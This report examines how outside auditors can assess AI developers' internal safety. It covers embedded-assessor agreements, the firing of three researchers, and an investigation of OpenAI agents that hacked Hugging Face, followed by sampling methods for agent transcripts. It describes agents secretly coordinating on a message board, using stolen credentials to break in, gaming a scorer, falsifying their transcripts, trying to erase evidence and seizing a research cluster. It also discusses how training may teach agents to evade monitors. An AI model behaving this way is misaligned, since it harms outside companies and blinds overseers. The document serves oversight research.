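METR was the only evaluator in the third tier when Anthropic announced the system. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights afterwards. A favourable review from a first-tier evaluator is weak evidence, because Anthropic could have blocked publication of an unfavourable one.

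The third tier allows much stronger conclusions than a questionnaire does. An auditor with an employee's access can come across an incident that nobody mentioned, and can check the company's statements against its systems. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but it can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was redacted.

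Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Excluding customer data does little harm to an audit of internal deployment. Legal privilege could be a bigger problem, because a company may have its lawyers lead the investigation of a serious incident and then treat their findings as privileged. Anthropic excludes architecture because of the high risk of leaks, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. But architecture can affect how much of a model's thinking appears in its written reasoning. In its 2025 checklist, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that the model did not do unusually large amounts of computation between visible word fragments. An auditor who can't see the architecture has to rely on the company's answer, and can't be sure how much of the model's thinking the transcripts leave out.

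Six people is also a small team. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that such a team would spend most of its time keeping up with documents and would leave something unreviewed. How much the team's size matters depends on the claim. In the running example, six people spending ten minutes on each transcript could read the 299 needed to support the 1% claim in about one working day. Reading the 295,000 needed for a good chance of finding one of 100 violations would take them about four and a half years.

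METR's *Updates* (2026) lists two further reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, published on 20 October and 5 November. The first covered misalignment (AI behaviour that conflicts with what its developers intend) in high-stakes settings. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summarised it as questioning the report's methodology but affirming that the risk was low. The review appeared five days after the embedding announcement, so most of the work was probably done earlier. The second review covered automated research. METR published it on the same day as a study of Anthropic's pace that McCandlish said was separate from the embedded programme and began well before it. It is therefore too early to judge from METR's publications how the third-tier terms work when a finding is embarrassing.

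### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised in September to give independent evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under a White House accord.

Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, will assess four claims about subversion (a model covertly working against its developer's intentions). The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The claim about internal use is absolute. The materials OpenAI has promised for the first stage include its monitoring systems and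 the behaviour they flagged, but flagged transcripts are a judgmental sample, so finding no subversion in them would reveal little about the other transcripts.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, but agreed not to withhold evidence just because it is unfavourable. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest candidates. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

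Apollo may publish something it learned from an employee only if it can establish the fact independently or if OpenAI formally attests to it. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that some agents ran for a week outside the logging system. Apollo would have no transcripts with which to confirm this. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions, but it can't publish what the engineer said. The rule is sensible because employees can be mistaken and an assessor shouldn't publish rumours, but it works worst for missing records, where an employee's word may be the only evidence. If OpenAI does attest, readers get a statement that Apollo may not have been able to check.

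METR will first examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. It can study versions of the model saved during the run, records of the attempts, and what the monitors caught, and it can set its own priorities within that run. If METR can sample the attempts at random, it could estimate how often the model misbehaved in them. That estimate would not apply to other runs or to agents working for OpenAI's staff. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope was narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The two have also agreed in principle on a wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but not yet on its scope.

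Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training. It could find that the tests miss an important kind of behaviour, but it could not tell whether that behaviour has occurred in internal use. A follow-up of about eight weeks, with broader access, is planned for early 2027. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi compares this to contract work, which seems fair, though the work may still make the models safer.

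As this report uses the terms, the four agreements are closer to evaluations than to compliance audits, although Apollo's work on internal use overlaps with both. None of them is mainly about whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, as thezvi also points out.

Critics said the agreements fell well short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told public radio that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI often approves the individual assessors as well as the interviewees. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

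OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can request company statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said it was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims. That may well be true of the chosen claims, but OpenAI had promised access like an employee's, and an employee can read Slack and talk to colleagues without asking permission. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, Apollo holds that a truly independent assessment requires employee-level access, although it valued its right to explain the pilot's limits publicly.

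### Who chooses the auditors

Both companies choose their own assessors, as Facebook did when it hired PwC. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the inspectors stationed permanently in large banks, but regulators choose those inspectors. Anthropic's best answer to this objection is that it gave up its veto over METR's findings, but it could still decline to renew the arrangement. CNA reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. It also reported that Anthropic became more open during the talks.

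Commercial ties add to the worry. Anthropic is working with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, on model evaluations and adversarial testing. Accenture helps clients adopt AI, so it has an interest in staying on good terms with AI developers. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire reportedly refused, which counts somewhat in its favour. An assessor has a conflict of interest if the company it assesses might one day buy it.

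METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations, including about $71 million in commitments over the six months ending in August 2026. It does accept free use of the companies' models for its research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Given these donations, losing the free use would probably hurt METR less than losing access to the companies' internal information, which it can't buy elsewhere.

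### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The dispute concerns what employees may tell an auditor.

OpenAI, which fired three safety researchers, said an internal investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders said the breach went beyond what the three had discussed in an open letter. They said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so, and that it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

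The researchers dispute this. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He responded that "talking to METR was my job". Korbak believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said he was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied.

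According to the Wall Street Journal's account in Hindustan Times, OpenAI suspected the three of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with the researcher. The three deny leaking anything and say they never received a written explanation of what information they had supposedly mishandled. OpenAI has not published one.

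Outsiders therefore can't tell which account is right, and both could be partly true, since an employee whose job is to talk to auditors can give them something the company has a legitimate reason to protect. The effect on other staff is the same either way. Wang said in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* that she worried employees would be too afraid to tell auditors what was really going on. Anthropic's staff at least know in advance what they may not share with METR, because the company lists the excluded categories. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo instead controls which employees may talk, which protects those on the list but gives everyone else another reason to keep quiet.

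## What did the records show investigators of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three outside investigators then examined the agents' transcripts. The first set OpenAI gave them held only about 25–30% of the messages about the attack, which they worked out by comparing the transcripts with a message board the agents had left. With a much larger set, the investigators revised their account of what the agents were trying to do and found that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

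### The break-in

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a secret code as proof. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from each other and from the internet. The specified flaw is useless in an estimated 30–40% of the target programs, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July, some of them discovered they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages.

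*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board by 13 July. Within hours, they had worked out how to calculate the secret code for any task, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a code obtained in the wrong way. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had set up no such check.

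Agents found Hugging Face users' credentials on the public internet on 10 July and were running commands on the company's servers the next day. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face a day later.

OpenAI's technical report shows that staff had seen at least some of the warning signs much earlier, before the attack. An internal team noticed agents using a message board in late May. On 27 June, staff following up a security alert traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using a board, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the test. The company's incident response leaders did not understand what the board meant.

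### Six days and seven questions

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. This work was separate from the two organisations' test of OpenAI's monitoring.

OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine, from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what the agents did and why, and whether the agents hid their actions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the design of the test had contributed to the incident.

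The agreement excluded several questions that an auditor would want to ask: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how well the company responded. The end date also left out the following week, when agents took over parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The start date mattered less than it seems to, because the investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July. For the rest of that period, they had OpenAI's attestation that they were missing no critical steps.

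The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks a thorough investigation requires: running the models involved, complete transcripts or environments for reconstructing events, staff interviews, and searches of the training data. At OpenAI, the investigators spoke to nine researchers in some depth and eventually received nearly complete transcripts for one week. They could not search the training data or run the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. (GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public, accounted for the other 5%.)

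OpenAI had shut the research model down, encrypted it and barred its own researchers from using it, which was a sensible precaution after the model had broken into another company. As a result, the investigators could only study what the agents had done, and couldn't test whether they would do it again or go further in other circumstances.

OpenAI could also redact any nonpublic information from the public report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. They were able to state at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. These terms were much better than those of the monitoring test, which gave the researchers no right to disclose redactions.

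### From 285 transcripts to 1,300

OpenAI chose the first transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's systems. It supplied about 80, then about 200 more when the investigators asked for them. The resulting set of about 285 was a judgmental sample selected by the organisation under investigation.

On their second visit, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators matched only three of these to transcripts. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and matched six. The first search had therefore missed at least half of the available matches, an example of low reviewer sensitivity.

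Fifteen messages are also too few for a precise estimate. Three out of 15 is compatible with a true share from 4% to 48%, at 95% confidence. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them, which narrows the range to about 20–30%. The true share was probably slightly higher, since this search will have missed some matches too.

The investigators asked for broader data on 3 August. They offered to continue without it as long as they could describe the gap, and OpenAI accepted because assembling the data would take time. The investigators' draft of 7 August warned that they had data on only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI confirmed this and invited them back to see a larger set. The extra week may have mattered as much as the warning, but the warning was harder to dismiss than a general complaint about missing data because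 it measured the gap.

OpenAI used a much simpler rule for the new set. It took every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained both the board's location and the two letters that agents put at the start of their messages. This produced 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from the research model and 122 from Sol. The new set partly overlapped with the earlier one, and together they gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts.

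They selected the board's messages in a similar way. The part of the software store that held the board contained about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million began with the two letters. Most of these were fragments of files that agents had split up to send. Once reassembled, the 1.2 million entries came to about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, plus some that the investigators couldn't classify.

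The investigators did not work directly with the other 18.8 million entries. They examined these entries with an OpenAI researcher and concluded that the entries were not deliberate messages, although a sample drawn by an AI model suggested that over 90% related to cheating. The conclusion is probably right, but even if only one in 1,000 of the entries had been a message, the investigators would have missed 18,800 messages.

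The wider set of records considerably changed the investigators' understanding of the incident. In a post on X, Greenblatt wrote that they learned about the falsified transcripts, the main coordinating agent and the overall structure of the agents' projects only on the third visit. Until then, they had thought the coordinator's name referred to a phase of a project. Now they could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it and see that agent's reasoning at the time.

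The keywords probably explain part of the difference. OpenAI had searched for steps in the intrusion, but much of the agents' planning was about the scorer. Such a search is better for establishing that a break-in happened than for explaining it. The extra data was only part of the reason. An earlier search for deception had missed the falsified entries, and the investigators found more of them after writing a new search for tampering.

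### Tracing 100 messages

On the third visit, the investigators repeated their completeness test with the full set of transcripts. They drew 100 random messages from the board, leaving out files, and had an AI agent search for the exact point in a transcript where each one was written. It found that point for 93 messages. For six others it found an agent that had probably written the message, or a script that sent it, but not the exact action. It found no author for the remaining one. (The detailed table in the Wijk and colleagues appendix adds up to 101, perhaps because it counts a message from an automated script twice.)

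The result supports two estimates. The first is the share of messages whose authors are among the 1,300 transcripts. There was one failure in 100, so the exact binomial upper bound on the missing share is 4.7% at 95% confidence. The second is the share of messages whose writing appears in a transcript, and there were seven failures on that measure.

| What the transcripts should contain | Found in 100 | Lower limit at 95% confidence |
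| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent that wrote the message | 99 | 95.3% |
| The exact action that wrote it | 93 | 87.3% |

The investigators concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. The test barely supports "over 95%", and "well over" depends on the best estimate of 99%. They also concluded that they had records of a little over 90% of the activity, which is a reasonable best estimate, though the true figure could be a few points lower.

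The second figure is smaller because many transcripts had gaps. Three of the sampled messages were written after the author's transcript ended. Two came from periods lost when the agent's computing environment reset, which also erased the agent's recent memory. One agent noticed messages on the board that it had evidently written but did not remember. The investigators used a separate method to estimate how much of the agents' activity the resets had erased. They first estimated 7.5%, then lowered this to 3–4%, but OpenAI redacted the reasons, so readers can't check the adjustment.

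Some agents tried to cause resets to wipe evidence from their transcripts. The investigators saw no sign that any had succeeded by 13 July, but there was weak evidence that agents' experiments with tampering had accidentally caused some resets. If so, the missing 3–4% is not a random sample and may contain a disproportionate amount of misconduct.

In this test, a missed match makes the records look less complete than they are, so the error is on the cautious side. A false match is more dangerous, because an AI model that wrongly attributed a message to one of the 1,300 transcripts would hide a gap in the records.

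The test also counted messages rather than agents, so agents that wrote little could be missing in fairly large numbers without the test showing it. For example, if 60 agents were missing from the set and each had posted ten messages, those 600 messages would be about 1% of the total, which fits the result, but the 60 agents would be equivalent to 5% of the 1,200 on the board.

Finally, the test depends on the board being complete. Agents also communicated elsewhere, including outside OpenAI's systems. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the messages sent through the software store, which the investigators found plausible but did not check carefully. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had enough control that they could have deleted messages fairly easily. The investigators found failed attempts at deletion and thought successful ones unlikely,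 but they had no transcripts from 19 July.

### Transcripts that agents had falsified

In at least 96 of the 1,300 transcripts (about 7%), an agent had falsified entries about what it did or what resulted. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Those that gave a reason said they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people.

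The figure of 96 is a minimum because it came from an AI search that the investigators knew had missed several cases, including one by the agent that started the main board. If the search caught four in five, the true number would be 120, or 9%. More skilful falsification might leave no trace, but the investigators thought it unlikely because they would have expected to see some cases between crude tests and perfect concealment. They also found no successful attempt to rewrite earlier entries.

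OpenAI attested that the transcripts it gave the investigators were unredacted, and the investigators saw no evidence to the contrary. Even if the attestation was true, it didn't make the transcripts authentic, because the falsification happened before OpenAI handed them over. An auditor who checked only the recorded actions against a list of forbidden ones could have been misled. The agents' written reasoning was more useful here, because they seemed uninterested in disguising it and openly discussed their experiments. Auditors can't count on future agents to leave their reasoning undisguised.

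### AI analysts that missed things

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens (word fragments) long. One million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes about 50 hours to read. If all 1,300 transcripts were that long, one person would need about 36 years of full-time work to read them. Ten minutes per transcript, as in the running example, would be far too little for agents like these.

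The investigators gave most of the transcript reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The agents searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour and wrote well over 1,000 pages. The investigators checked what they could by hand but did not have time to read much of the output from some searches.

The analysts made serious mistakes. One left out a large amount of data from a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They could not reliably distinguish tampering with transcripts from tampering with the scorer, so the investigators merged the two categories. Greenblatt wrote that their work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, and that he "semi-jokingly" called the project a "slop-vestigation". The investigators thought a competent person with enough time would have avoided most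 of these errors.

Some of the AI work was easy to test. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the analysts helped build a method for estimating them from occasions when an agent happened to see a clock. The investigators tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the known time, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The method did worse where clock readings were sparse, and its largest error was about nine hours. The investigators had no similar set of known answers for questions about what an agent intended.

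Using Sol for the analysis was also a problem because Sol agents had taken part in the attack. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst then suggested that the first might have made it sound too bad, because other agents on the board had approved the change. A second reviewer helps much less if both reviewers share the outlook of the agent they are reviewing.

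The investigators noticed no lies by Sol. Cotra told Axios, in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, that they did not believe it had deceived them but had no way to confirm this. Greenblatt saw no strong reason to expect deliberate sabotage. Ordinary bias is probably the bigger worry here, and it is enough to weaken some of the findings.

Relying on Sol's analysis weakens some findings more than others. If Sol reports a falsified entry, a person can check it in the transcript, but checking a report that nothing was found would mean repeating the search. The investigators reported that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, that none did so, and that agents rarely reasoned about hiding from people. These findings depend on Sol recognising the relevant passages, and a model inclined to see the agents' behaviour charitably is most likely to miss the passages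 about hiding.

### Was it independent?

Critics objected that the team was too small, the questions too narrow and OpenAI's editorial control too great for the investigation to be independent. Some argued that the investigators should have withdrawn when they learned that the agents had begun coordinating before the period they could properly examine. According to OpenAI, the research model's training overlapped with the earlier message boards, so the origin of the behaviour may well lie in records the investigators never saw.

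The investigators said in their defence that they had stated these limits openly and had not claimed to explain the behaviour's origins. They praised OpenAI for inviting them in while its own inquiry was under way, for answering questions freely and for twice extending a visit planned for two days. They also argued that nobody could have analysed so much data in the time available without AI. That is true, but critics had also objected to the limited time.

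Withdrawing would probably have left the public worse informed. OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day that the investigators published their 91 pages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* says that the company's report quotes essentially none of the models' reasoning. Before the investigation, outsiders believed that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. The investigators showed that the agents already had the answers.

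The criticism of OpenAI's control is stronger. Besides redacting, the company suggested changes to the report's emphasis and tone, and the investigators accepted some. They acknowledged that not wanting to discourage other developers from inviting outsiders had affected their editing decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. The published findings are unflattering, so OpenAI did not remove everything embarrassing, but readers still have to take the investigators' word that nothing else important is missing.

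The narrow date range may have been the most serious limit on the records. Between 13 and 19 July, agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Platformer quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argued that the public evidence does not rule out that agents then set up lasting hidden operations inside the company, or even copied their own models out of it, though he doubted that they had. The investigators could not help settle the question because their transcripts stopped on 13 July.

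## How could an auditor sample AI agents' work inside a company?

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI selected transcripts by searching for signs of an attack it already knew about. An auditor who wants to know how often a company's agents break a rule has no known attack to search for and needs a sampling plan. For the developer whose agents run 10 million sessions a month and are forbidden to use credentials they were not given, the auditor must first decide which sessions count.

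### Defining the population

The population should cover every session that any model ran for any team, including unreleased models, versions without safety filters, tests and training runs. Tests should count even if a developer says they aren't real work, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test.

In 2026, Anthropic missed an incident because it had defined the population of transcripts to search too narrowly. It scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and on 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude had broken into outside systems. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it found other runs with internet access that its search had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic could not have found by reading the original 141,000 more carefully.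 Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, many tests unrelated to hacking, and the logs of agents that other agents had started. It found no further cases as severe.

Another reason to include training runs is that training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment, a possibility METR raises in its proposals for assessing the risk of losing control of AI. If training penalises an agent whenever a monitor catches it stealing a key, the agent may learn to avoid the monitor rather than to stop stealing, and the finished model's transcripts will look better than they should. Transcripts from early in training might still show the thefts. The auditor should report a separate rate for training, though, because training can generate so many sessions that they would dominate a combined rate.

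The auditor also has to decide what counts as a violation before reading any transcripts, including whether to count cases where an agent tries an engineer's key and the system rejects it. A company that counted only successful attempts would get a lower rate from the same transcripts than an auditor who counted them all. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should be able to define their own metrics and criteria instead of just validating the ones a company has chosen.

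### Sessions, jobs and groups of agents

The session is the simplest unit to sample, but a single session may not make sense on its own. One agent might find a key, a second might pass it on, and a third might use it without information about where it came from.

A good compromise is to draw sessions at random, then also read other sessions on the same jobs and those of any agents the sampled agents exchanged messages with. This makes large groups much easier to find. If the auditor draws 3,000 of the 10 million sessions, a particular lone session has a 0.03% chance of being drawn. But the auditor has about a 30% chance of drawing at least one member of a group of 1,200 agents, about as many as used OpenAI's message board.

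When estimating the rate, the auditor should count only the sessions drawn at random, because counting the connected sessions too would give large groups too much weight. The method relies on the company's logs to show which agents were in contact, so it can miss a group that communicates through an unrecorded channel.

### Dividing the sessions by risk

Some sessions are much more likely than others to contain a stolen credential. Suppose 1 million of the developer's sessions can reach real company systems, and the other 9 million run in sealed test environments that contain no real credentials. The auditor can afford to read 3,000 transcripts, and all of them turn out to be clean. How many violations the result still allows, at 95% confidence, depends on how the auditor divided the reading:

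| Transcripts read (real access / sealed) | Limit for sessions with real access | Limit for sealed sessions | Limit overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 / 2,700 | about 10,000 | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| 2,000 / 1,000 | about 1,500 | about 27,000 | about 27,000 |
| 3,000 / 0 | about 1,000 | none | none |

Concentrating the sample on the risky sessions gives the auditor a better chance of finding violations and a much tighter upper limit on how many those sessions contain. But it loosens the overall limit, because the sample then provides less evidence about the 9 million sealed sessions. The auditor can solve this by testing the seals. If the tests show that no agent in a sealed environment could reach a credential, only the 1 million risky sessions remain, and 3,000 clean transcripts put an upper limit of about 1,000 on the violations among them.

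The auditor should still sample some sealed sessions. Anthropic's four incidents all happened in tests that were supposed to have no internet access but had it because of a misconfiguration. The auditor should also make a separate group of the sessions that the company's own monitor never read, and sample it more heavily because nobody else has looked at them.

The auditor can also give each session its own chance of selection instead of using a few groups. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest samples content this way every day to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its policies. Content with more views or a higher risk score is more likely to enter the sample, but everything else keeps a small chance. The estimate corrects for the uneven selection.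 In an audit, a session with a 1 in 100 chance of selection would count as 100 sessions, and one with a 1 in 10,000 chance would count as 10,000.

This gives the right answer on average, but a single violation in a session that looked safe would add 10,000 to the estimate. Pinterest therefore tracks how much precision it loses because of the uneven weights. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) combines the two approaches, using risk groups to protect against bad scores and weighted selection within each group.

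### Who draws the numbers

The auditor should draw the random numbers, and only after the developer has handed over the full list of sessions. A developer that knew the selection earlier could tidy up those sessions or leave them off the list. Agents shouldn't be able to tell before acting whether the auditor has selected them, either. *Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026) shows that a sampled audit gives an unbiased rate only under this condition, which is automatically met if the auditor selects a session after it has ended.

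The auditor should also choose the period without notice, so that staff can't prepare for the review as FBI offices could. But a sample from a single month supports conclusions only about that month. If the company keeps its transcripts long enough, the auditor can wait until the end of the year and draw sessions from all twelve months.

### Letting a classifier look first

Even a well-divided sample leaves millions of sessions unread. An automated classifier can go through all of them at low cost and flag the ones that look like violations. People then read a random sample of the flagged sessions and a separate random sample of the rest. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) traces this method, called two-stage sampling, to Tenenbein, who in 1970 worked out how to divide a budget between a cheap, fallible classification and an expensive, exact one. In 1983, Begg and Greenes showed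 that when people check cases selectively after a screening test, the analysis is biased unless it accounts for the selection.

Suppose that in a later month violations are more common than before. The classifier flags 10,000 of the 10 million sessions, and people who recognise every violation read 500 of those and 3,000 of the others:

| Group | Sessions | Read | Violations found | Estimated violations | Range at 95% confidence |
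| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 10,000 | 500 | 50 | 1,000 | about 750 to 1,300 |
| Unflagged | 9,990,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 to about 10,000 |

Almost all the uncertainty comes from the unflagged group, although the auditor read six times as many transcripts there and found no violations. The classifier may have caught anywhere from about 9% of the violations to all of them. Finding one violation among the 3,000 unflagged transcripts would have raised the estimated total from 1,000 to about 4,300.

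With time for another 9,500 transcripts, the auditor could read all the remaining flagged sessions and get an exact count of violations in that group, but the unflagged sessions could still contain up to 10,000. Reading 9,500 more unflagged sessions instead and finding no violations would lower that limit to about 2,400. A company that wants to stop violations is right to spend its time on the flagged sessions, but an auditor who wants to know how many violations there were should spend most of the time on the unflagged ones.

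Medical researchers have a similar problem when they use software to identify patients with a disease from medical records. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) simulates a design in which reviewers check every patient the software flags, plus a random pilot sample of the others. The reviewers use the pilot to find which risk groups contain the most missed cases and decide where to look next. In the simulations, 5% to 20% of patients had the disease, and the pilot covered 50 to 150 unflagged patients. A pilot that small would almost never contain a stolen credential, so it wouldn't show an auditor of AI agents where to look.

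### The elusion test

Lawyers, too, sample what their software has discarded. In a large lawsuit, each side has to hand over its relevant documents, and software may rank millions of documents so that people read only those most likely to be relevant. In an elusion test, reviewers read a random sample of the discarded documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines elusion as the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. Lawyers can then estimate recall, the share of all relevant documents that the search found. Government regulators often ask for that figure, according to *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, a manual from the software vendor Relativity.

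ACEDS, a professional association for specialists in this work, gives an example in which reviewers find three relevant documents in a sample of 1,078 discards. The discard pile probably contains between 60 and 810 relevant documents, so recall is between 83% and 99%, which is good for a lawsuit. But if three of 1,078 unflagged agent sessions contained violations, the same range of rates would imply between about 6,000 and 81,000 violations in the whole unflagged group. If the flagged group contained 1,000 violations, the classifier would have caught between 1% and 14% of the total.

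Lawyers also came to favor samples of 2,399 documents, which are large enough to estimate elusion with a 2% margin of error. For the unflagged sessions, that margin is about 200,000 sessions. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) says vendors and commentators grossly exaggerate how accurately sampling can measure recall, and this criticism is even more relevant to rare violations by AI agents.

Other parts of legal practice would transfer better. ACEDS warns that sampling only the discarded documents can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling those that reviewers have classified as relevant or irrelevant. For AI agents, this would mean rechecking some flagged sessions that the company's staff had cleared. *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (2024) builds blind assessments into the review. An auditor could do this by mixing flagged and unflagged sessions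 without labels, because readers who know that a session is unflagged may expect it to be clean and read it less carefully.

### Correcting an AI reviewer's mistakes

If an AI model reads the transcripts instead of people, the auditor has to correct for its errors. Let r be its sensitivity and f its false-positive rate, meaning the share of clean sessions that it reports as violations. If the true violation rate is θ, the AI will report a share of rθ + f(1 − θ) on average. Solving for θ gives:

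θ = (reported share − f) / (r − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI models that grade other models' answers. People check a subset of the AI's verdicts to estimate r and f. Suppose the AI reads all 10,000 flagged sessions and reports 1,250 violations, and the human-checked subset shows that it catches 80% of violations (r) and wrongly reports 5% of clean sessions (f). The corrected rate is (0.125 − 0.05) / (0.8 − 0.05) = 10%, or 1,000 violations. The AI found 800 of these, missed 200, and wrongly reported 450 clean sessions.

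The estimates of r and f are uncertain too, and having the AI read more sessions doesn't reduce that uncertainty. Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that includes it. In one of their examples, narrowing the interval to less than 10 percentage points takes about 200 human-checked cases. They suggest starting with a small pilot, such as ten real violations and ten clean sessions, to decide which type to check more of.

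The human-checked subset can contain a higher share of violations than the population, because the formula uses separate error rates for violations and clean sessions. But each error rate has to be the same in the subset as in the population. Dobi and colleagues warn that risky content may be systematically harder to judge, so they draw the human-checked cases from the same random sample they use for the estimate.

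An auditor testing a rate claim can convert the tolerable rate instead of the result, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does. With r at 80% and f at 5%, a tolerable rate of 1% becomes a reported share of 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.01, or 5.75%. The AI would report 5% even for a company with no violations, so the auditor needs a very good estimate of f to distinguish between two numbers less than a percentage point apart.

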